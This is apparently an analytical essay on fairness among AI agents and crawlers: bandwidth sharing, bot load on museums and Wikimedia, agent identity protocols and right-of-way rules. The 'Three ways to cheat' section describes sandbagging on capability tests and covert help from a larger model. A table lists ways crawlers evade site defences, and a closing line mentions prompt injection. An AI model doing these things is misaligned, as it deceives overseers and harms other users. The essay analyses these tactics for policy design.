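Google's BBR algorithm, introduced in 2016, continuously estimates how much the link can carry rather than waiting for lost packets. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that BBR accounts for about 40 per cent of internet traffic by volume. Much of the rest uses Cubic, an older kind of algorithm that slows down when it loses packets.

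In one test, a single connection using the original BBR took 40 per cent of a link it shared with 16 Cubic connections. Each Cubic connection got less than 4 per cent, compared with an equal share of about 6 per cent. BBR also took 40 per cent when it competed with only one Cubic connection, so it wasn't adjusting to the number of competitors.

The current version, BBRv3, is harder to judge. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that it took close to its fair share when competing with a single connection using the older algorithm, Cubic, at a router that could hold only a short queue. When the queue could grow long, Cubic took more than BBRv3. Installing a different router can therefore change which algorithm takes the larger share.

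Distance may matter as well. Another team found that BBRv3 dominated Cubic on short queues. Sarpkaya and colleagues suspect that longer delays explain the difference from their own results, since Cubic recovers from losses more slowly when its packets travel further. Brown et al. (2024) maintain that BBRv3 still takes more than the traditional standard allows, but they are more concerned that companies met so little resistance when they deployed such algorithms.

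A slow computer can also put a sender at a disadvantage. *2BRobust* (2026) describes tests on virtual machines, which are rented slices of a larger computer. A sender with only a quarter of a processor's time got about 30 per cent of a link that it shared with a sender whose machine had no such limit, even after the researchers had improved the slower sender's software. Fair queueing wouldn't fix this, because a router can't forward packets that a slow computer hasn't sent yet. An agent on the cheapest hosting plan could have the same problem.

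*Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) ran popular services against each other in pairs over a controlled link, because people use whole services rather than bare algorithms. The losing service got 72 per cent of its max-min fair share on average. The worst result came when OneDrive competed with Mega, a file-sharing service that downloads over five connections at once. On a link of 50 megabits per second, the OneDrive download got 16 per cent of its fair share, or about 4 megabits per second instead of 25.

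Equal shares for six connections would have left OneDrive with about 8 megabits, so the number of connections doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers suspect the rest is because Mega downloads in bursts. Its five connections wait for each other and then restart together, before some competing algorithms have had time to speed up.

YouTube's videos also use a version of BBR, yet most services got more than their fair share against YouTube on a slow link. So the algorithm alone isn't enough to predict which service will crowd out others. Most of the operators the researchers contacted were surprised by the unfair results, which suggests that much of the harm is accidental.

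A developer of AI agents could cause the same sort of harm without noticing, especially if it measured only how well its own agents did. Philip, Seshan and colleagues propose audits that would address this. A company would publish a minimum standard, for example that competing traffic should get at least a quarter of its fair share. It would also keep records of its tests and promise to fix any repeatable breach within 180 days. But the proposal is voluntary, and so far nobody is responsible for punishing a company that ignores it.

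### Crawlers and small websites

A fair share of bandwidth doesn't help an agent much if the website it is trying to reach has crashed. Crawlers, programs that follow links and download what they find, now put a heavy load on many sites. Companies use them to collect training data for AI models, and AI agents add to the traffic when they look things up for users.

A site's owner can use a standard file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay out of parts of the site. The file can't block a crawler, so the crawler's operator decides whether to comply. Search companies mostly complied for years because they thought it was in their long-term interest. A company that wants to copy a site once for training data has less reason to stay on good terms with the owner.

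*Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) surveyed museums, libraries, archives and similar institutions with online collections. Of 43 respondents, 39 had seen traffic rise recently. Twenty-seven of those attributed the rise at least partly to bots, and seven more thought bots might be contributing. Almost all the respondents who described their experiences had tried updating robots.txt, but none reported a significant drop in traffic as a result.

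The survey probably exaggerates how common the problem is, since institutions with trouble had more reason to answer. Many also had to guess where their traffic came from. Still, some individual cases are hard to explain any other way. The library of the University of North Carolina received about 15 searches containing "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, then 11,329 on one day in December.

The crawlers tend to arrive in bursts. One collection normally had about 500 visits a day, but roughly once a month the number jumped to around 10,000. Another went down for about three minutes every day. One respondent said of the bots' operators, "If they wanted us dead, we'd be dead," and Weinberg attributes the damage to indifference rather than malice.

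These crawlers would lose little by slowing down. If the operator spread that monthly burst evenly over 30 days, it would add just over 300 visits a day to the usual 500. Training data is rarely needed within the hour, whereas a person who finds the site down may not come back. For a small collection, the problem is largely the timing of visits, which a right-of-way rule can solve.

Wikipedia's host, the Wikimedia Foundation, can absorb sudden surges in traffic but has to pay for the total volume. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, report that bandwidth use has risen by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of bots. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, specify that this rise was in multimedia downloads.

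Bots account for 35 per cent of Wikimedia's page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in five caching centres. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which the main data centres supply at greater cost. Making crawlers wait would spread out this work without reducing it, so Wikimedia also needs a quota or a price.

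### Who bears the cost of keeping crawlers out

Site owners have tried several defences, and each one also burdens people who weren't causing the problem.

| Defence | How a large crawler can get round it | Who else it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit for each internet address | Use many addresses | People who share an address, as in a school |
| Blocking a country or network | Use addresses elsewhere | Every reader there |
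| Proof-of-work challenge | Buy computing time | Readers with old phones, small crawlers |
| Signed identity | Arrive unsigned and imitate a person | Crawlers that sites don't recognise |
| Paid access | Keep copying the public pages | Crawlers that can't pay |

A rate limit is the closest equivalent to fair queueing, and it raises the same problem of deciding who counts as one user. Some of Weinberg's respondents saw bots arrive from hundreds of thousands of addresses. If each address were limited to one page a second, a crawler with 200,000 addresses could request 200,000 pages a second, while a school whose 300 pupils all appear under one address would have to share one page a second.

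Blocking has similar side effects. Some collections shut out all visitors from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil. A commercial filter misclassified one school as a bot and locked it out, and the collection couldn't override the filter.

A proof-of-work challenge makes the visitor's computer solve a puzzle before the site sends a page. Typically, the computer tries one number after another until a standard calculation gives a result that starts with enough zeros. Finding the number takes many attempts, but the site can check it by running the calculation once.

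Suppose the puzzle takes a laptop one second and an old phone five. At the laptop's speed, a crawler that solved it for each of a million pages would need about 278 hours of processor time. At 5 cents an hour, that would cost about $14, which is trivial for an AI company. Sites could make the puzzle harder, but the person with the old phone would also wait longer. The defence works best against crawlers that nobody has adapted to solve the puzzle, and it gives an advantage to whoever has the most computing power.

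CAPTCHAs, the tests meant to tell people from bots, have become harder for people as AI has gotten better at solving them. Many collections hesitate to require a login, even a free one, because they are meant to be open to everybody. Some also want certain bots to visit, such as search engines and partners' programs that build on their collections.

Bots normally supply their own names, which can be false. Blocking bots by name therefore stops those that use their real names and gives operators a reason to use false ones. A signed identity would let a site verify which company runs a bot. The site could then put all of a company's requests in a single queue. This would address the main weakness of rate limits, which is that a company can get around them by using many addresses.

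Sites might admit only the few signatures they recognise. They might then turn away a graduate student's crawler or a new search engine that behaves well, while admitting the largest companies. A rule meant to restrain strong users would then protect them from competition. A slow lane for unknown crawlers would reduce that risk if it had enough capacity to be useful.

### Paid access and the commons

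Wikimedia Enterprise sells access to companies that reuse Wikimedia's content heavily. Customers get reliable, consistently formatted data, and their payments help cover server costs. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are among those that have agreed to pay. Wikipedia also offers free bulk downloads, so the software developer Willison (2025) sees no excuse for crawling it page by page.

Small museums may find this model harder to copy. Crawler operators build their software to read ordinary web pages and would have to adapt it to each museum's special data feed. One of Weinberg's respondents rejected building such a feed because bots might use the version of the site made for people instead. A small museum also has little bargaining power, since an AI company can do without its collection more easily than without Wikipedia.

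Khattar and Kostakis object that Wikimedia's deals come uncomfortably close to enclosure, in which landowners fenced off land that others had used in common. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia so that knowledge could circulate freely, and a few rich companies now turn the volunteers' work into private products. If those companies also become a major source of Wikipedia's income, they could influence how it is run by threatening to stop paying.

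The two researchers still regard a charge for heavy commercial use as a minimum form of reciprocity, because without it small donors subsidise AI companies. In their view, the charge becomes enclosure when the terms are secret, a few companies dominate, and the community has no meaningful say. They suggest limiting the share of Wikimedia's budget that can come from any one client or sector, and reserving some of the money for under-resourced language editions.

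For weaker agents, the quality of free access matters most. A student's agent isn't harmed when Microsoft pays for a faster service, as long as the public pages and downloads remain usable, but it would lose a great deal if Wikimedia let them deteriorate to attract more paying customers. A guaranteed minimum level of free service would protect against this better than a promise that the content will stay free.

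Wikimedia plans to keep preferential access for people and for uses that serve its mission, with different levels of access and enforceable limits for automated traffic. This is close to a right-of-way rule under which readers go first and bulk users wait or pay. But it is hard to apply. Petrillo and Müller warn that bots are hard to tell apart, so a limit aimed at one careless company can also restrict everyone else who reuses Wikipedia.

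## How could anyone tell which agent must yield, and whether it did?

Every right-of-way rule for AI agents involves some version of Wikimedia's trouble telling bots apart. The difficulty depends on the rule's criterion for which agent must yield.

| Ground for the duty | What others must observe | Who could check it | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order or position | When each request arrived | The server or marketplace, from its own log | Send requests early, just in case |
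| Hampered status | Whether the agent really cannot pause | Whoever can see the cause, such as a payment company | Claim the status falsely |
| General capability | How well the agent does this kind of task | A tester | Do badly in the test |

Servers already log when requests arrive, so a rule based on arrival order needs almost nothing new. The time must come from the server's clock, since an agent could backdate its own request. The log must also keep withdrawn requests, or it will omit the agents that lost out, as ordinary stock exchange records do.

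When a ship shows lights signalling a breakdown, a nearby watchkeeper can often see that it is drifting. An agent halfway through a payment looks like any other agent from outside, but the payment company knows that it has reserved the buyer's money for an unfinished purchase. The company could confirm this in a signed note, valid for one minute, so the marketplace would not have to rely on the agent's word. Some agents might start payments just to get notes, so the marketplace would have to limit how many each principal could use. For other conditions, such as an urgent need for a plumber, no third party is readily available to confirm the claim.

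Capability takes far more work to establish. Suppose one agent gets the better result in 60 per cent of its test negotiations against another, when equally capable agents would each do so in 50 per cent. A tester needs about 190 negotiations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the stronger agent does better in only 55 per cent, the tester needs about 780.

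Those results would cover only one kind of task. Even within bargaining, GPT-5-mini lost much more to a stronger opponent as a seller than as a buyer. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising a paper by Chan and colleagues on infrastructure for AI agents, compares independent certification of an agent's capabilities to the energy stars on washing machines. But a model update could change an agent after certification without its owner noticing, and make the results worthless.

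### Proving who sent a request

An agent can show which company runs it by signing its requests, as connected cars sign their messages. The museum checks each signature against a key that the company publishes on its website. The signature covers the site's address and the time, so someone who copied it couldn't use it on another site or after it expired. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is adapting this method for bots.

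The signature doesn't show which person the agent is acting for. To establish that, the person can log in to a website and approve the agent's access. The site then gives the agent a token that permits only certain actions. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) describes a traveller who lets an agent use accounts with two airlines to compare fares and book flights.

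The travel company could instead connect all its travellers through its own account. A server that gave each principal an equal share might then count a million travellers as one principal. This is the reverse of the splitting problem, and it would hurt people who use a popular service.

Many people give an agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the American standards agency NIST, points out that the website may then be unable to tell the agent from the person. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, tied to its user's identity. Businesses can arrange this for their own staff, but they have little control over the agents that customers bring. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, so NIST recommends tokens that also require the agent to prove it holds a secret key.

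Agents often pass work to other agents, which makes the principal harder to trace. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) proposes that no agent in such a chain should be able to pass on more authority than it received, and that every agent should be able to identify whoever first authorised the task. If the data company's agent enlisted 49 helpers and passed this information to the museum, the museum could put all 50 in one queue.

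A lasting identifier would also let websites track what people's agents do. Reddy and colleagues suggest temporary identifiers or pseudonyms, as long as somebody can still hold the principal to account. Chan and colleagues favour a trusted intermediary that keeps the personal details and certifies that a real person stands behind the agent. The intermediary would still need rules about when to release those details, for example to make a contract binding.

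Agents can also publish descriptions of themselves. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol started by Google that lets agents exchange tasks, this description is called an Agent Card. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must list the agent's name, version, skills and capabilities, but a signature is optional. "Capabilities" here means technical features, such as sending an answer in pieces, not bargaining ability. Even a signed card can contain false claims, as a car's signed message can.

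### Three ways to cheat

A rule that favours weak agents gives strong ones a reason to pose as weak. A test can show that an agent is good at arithmetic but not that it is bad at it, because a capable agent can fail on purpose. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that language models could be made to hit a chosen lower score on a capability test. Attempts to make a model copy a weaker model's answers had only mediocre success, so the pattern of mistakes might expose some agents that are only posing as weak.

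Golf has a similar problem because players with worse records get extra strokes. Its World Handicap System normally counts only the best 8 of a player's last 20 rounds. If a marketplace rated agents this way, a strong agent would have to deliberately do badly in 13 of its last 20 deals before any of the bad ones counted, which would cost its principal money. But an erratic weak agent could lose its protection after a few lucky deals, and a new agent would have no record.

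The marketplace could instead check which model an agent is running. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Other parties would recheck this identity at every critical operation. An update would change the signature, so the marketplace would know that the agent's old test results no longer applied.

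This check requires developers to reveal what they are running, which may be hard to prove for people who run agents on their own computers. It can also miss outside help, since a small, certified model could secretly get its offers from a larger one.

Splitting one agent into many defeats any rule that gives each agent an equal share. A registration fee discourages this, but the fee has to be high. Suppose a day's full use of the museum's server is worth 60 pounds to the data company, the museum divides capacity equally among registered agents, and the student has one agent. The company gets half the capacity with one agent and two-thirds with two. If registration costs 1 pound per agent, the company will register seven, because the seventh adds capacity worth 1.07 pounds and an eighth would add 0.83 pounds.

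The museum would have to charge more than 10 pounds to make even a second agent unprofitable, and the student would have to pay that charge too. Counting principals instead of agents works better, but the company could still use subsidiaries or pay strangers to lend their names. People who can't or won't identify themselves might also lose access.

A stronger agent can also use a published weakness to choose its victims. Nearly every seller would like to know which buyers bargain badly, whereas most ships gain nothing from a stranger's breakdown. Teodor (2026) warns in *Problem Statement*, an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, that public lists of agents help attackers find targets. He wants agents to stay hidden until both sides have agreed to communicate. This would suit a shopper's agent better than a small shop's, since the shop needs strangers to find it.

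Even if a marketplace kept its register of weak agents secret and told sellers only when stricter rules applied, that instruction would reveal that the buyer's agent was weak. The marketplace could make the instruction less revealing by giving some stronger agents the same protection. If 10 of 100 buyers' agents were weak and the marketplace also protected 30 others at random, a seller that received the instruction would have a one-in-four chance of facing a weak agent. The drawback is that sellers would have to follow the stricter rules with 30 agents that didn't need protection. The marketplace would also have to protect the same 40 agents every day, because if the 30 changed, sellers could identify the weak agents as the ones that were always protected.

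### Agents that always yield

A rule can fail in the opposite way if an agent yields to everybody. In a 2009 test, one of Google's self-driving cars got stuck at a four-way stop. It waited for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward and it never took its turn.

The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball concluded in a 2018 paper that pedestrians could push in front of cautious self-driving cars with impunity, and that the delays might put people off using such cars in cities. His paper relies on a theoretical model and the earlier evidence is a single incident, so neither shows how often people push in. But Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since deliberately made its robotaxis more assertive.

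An AI agent that yields too readily could wait forever. If students' agents used the museum's full capacity of 20 pages a second all day, a company's agent that always let them go first would never get a page. Computer operating systems deal with this by raising a job's priority the longer it waits, a method called ageing. The museum could give the company's agent a turn after a minute's wait but limit each turn to 20 pages, which would delay the next student by only a second.

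Ageing wouldn't help an agent that gave up its own turn when challenged. To detect this, its principal would need a record of how often it yielded and how often the rule required it to. If the rule gave it priority in half its encounters and it yielded in 90 per cent of them, others would be taking its turns.

### What the current protocols cover

None of the main agent protocols is known to have a rule for which of two agents must yield. They mostly establish what an agent can do, who authorised it and how it exchanges messages.

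| Protocol or proposal | What it is for | Closest thing to a priority rule |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Exchanging tasks between agents | An agent ranks its own connection methods |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connecting agents to tools and data | A server can rate how important a piece of content is |
| Agent Payments Protocol and Agentic Commerce Protocol | Letting agents make authorised purchases | None |
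| Reddy and colleagues | Requirements for future agent protocols | A signal for a task's priority |
| Teodor | Requirements for private contact between agents | None, but either agent may refuse contact |

In A2A, an agent can send another agent a message, check on a task or cancel it, but these operations don't determine whose task comes first. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog's official summary of the protocol's July 2026 version lists changes such as simpler connections and stronger authorization, but doesn't mention yielding.

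The two payment protocols date from 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records of what a user asked for and what the agent put in the cart. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets an agent pay with a token limited to a particular seller and amount. If two authorised agents want a shop's last unit, the shop still has to decide which one gets it.

The priority signal in Reddy and colleagues' draft comes closest to an answer. It is meant to let critical tasks run ahead of less important ones, but the draft doesn't specify who sets the priority or who must wait. Unless somebody checked the signals, an agent could mark all its tasks as critical. The draft is only a proposal, and its May 2026 version expired in November. Teodor's draft expired in September.

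A web server can already tell an agent to wait by answering its request with the standard code 429, "Too Many Requests", and adding the number of seconds before the agent should try again. The museum could send this code to the company's agent whenever a student's agent was waiting. The museum would still need its own rule for deciding when to send the code, and the company's agent might ignore it.

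A yielding rule could also begin as an optional extension to MCP. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP now has a formal system for such extensions, which developers can add without changing the core protocol. But an optional rule binds only those who adopt it, and stronger agents would have the least reason to do so.

### NIST's work on agent standards

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) consists of voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, support for open protocols, and research on security and identity. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the most relevant project, which would show organisations how to identify their agents, limit what those agents may do, link them to particular users and log their actions.

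The project begins with agents inside businesses and other organisations, where managers have more control over them. For now, it leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, and the museum would have to treat both the student's agent and the data company's as agents of that kind. Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, which a right-of-way rule would need, but they don't propose an order of priority.

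The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's guidance isn't binding but often influences what regulators expect and what organisations require when they buy software. Even the American government has no shared system for identifying agents across its agencies, as the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Who would act on a quiet breach?

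Suppose the museum requires the company's agent to pause whenever a student's agent is waiting, but the company's agent keeps downloading while one waits. The student's agent finds the server slow, gives up, and comes back half a minute later to fetch its 20 pages. The server never fails and nobody complains.

The museum is best placed to notice a breach, since its log shows that a student's request waited while the company's agent kept receiving pages. It could slow the company's requests for an hour as a penalty. It could also prevent the breach by holding back the company's requests automatically, which would make punishment unnecessary.

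If the museum did use fines, it could keep them small because of its log. In the earlier contest over a server slot, a breach was worth 10 if the weaker agent backed down. If the log caught nine breaches in ten, a fine of just over 11 would be enough to deter them. If the museum relied on complaints instead and received one for every hundred breaches, the fine would have to be 1,000.

American law already gives platforms wide power to keep agents out. Pattison and colleagues describe a case from 2000 in which a court barred a crawler that generated about 1.5 per cent of the daily traffic on eBay's auction site. More recently, in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a court has been moving toward requiring an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform.

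An operator may use that power selectively. A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale has a reason to overlook breaches by its biggest seller, or to block an agent that helps customers shop elsewhere. Pattison and colleagues would allow a platform to restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means. By that standard, slowing an agent for an hour is easier to defend than banning it permanently.

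The agent's developer could correct the behaviour in every copy at once. But it might never learn of the breach, because its records show a successful download and may not show that anyone else was waiting. The company that pays the developer also benefited from the breach, because it got its pages sooner. If the museum had sent a 429 code, the developer's records would at least show that the agent ignored an instruction to wait.

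Current guidance on reporting incidents wouldn't fill this gap. The voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) include notifying affected parties and the government. They concern significant actions that fall outside an agent's instructions and break controls set by its own operator. A half-minute delay at somebody else's server is too small to qualify, and the museum's rule isn't a control set by the agent's operator.

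A regulator is unlikely to open a case because one student lost half a minute, either. It could instead require large companies to keep logs, then check them for a pattern, such as an agent that broke the rule in a thousand encounters. A fixed fine for each breach would also work better than ordinary damages, since the student lost almost nothing that a court could measure.

A harmless traffic violation can go unpunished when no human is driving. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn. They had no driver to ticket, so they reported the turn to the company. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which puts the violation on record even if nobody was hurt.

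Similar rules for AI agents would need to specify whether the principal or the developer is responsible. A company can't easily blame the software. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But unlike the student, that customer could show a financial loss.

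Courts or marketplaces could reverse some breaches. If the stronger agent jumped the queue for a shop's last unit, the shop could cancel the sale and offer the item to the other buyer. Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversals might lead developers and users to supervise their agents less, and suggest that users could pay part of the cost. The breach at the museum can't be reversed, because the student has already waited.

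Other agents could punish the company by refusing to deal with it. Under Teodor's proposal, either agent could withdraw consent at any time, and communication would stop immediately. But the student's agent doesn't know who slowed it down, and the company doesn't need anything from it. A boycott would work better against a seller that relied on thousands of buyers' agents, if those agents could share reliable reports about it. But rivals might submit false reports, and a coordinated boycott could break competition law.

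Refusing to deal also requires judgement, which a weak agent may lack. Teodor notes that an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent approve a contact it should reject. The agents that most need to refuse a stronger one may therefore be the easiest to persuade to deal with it.
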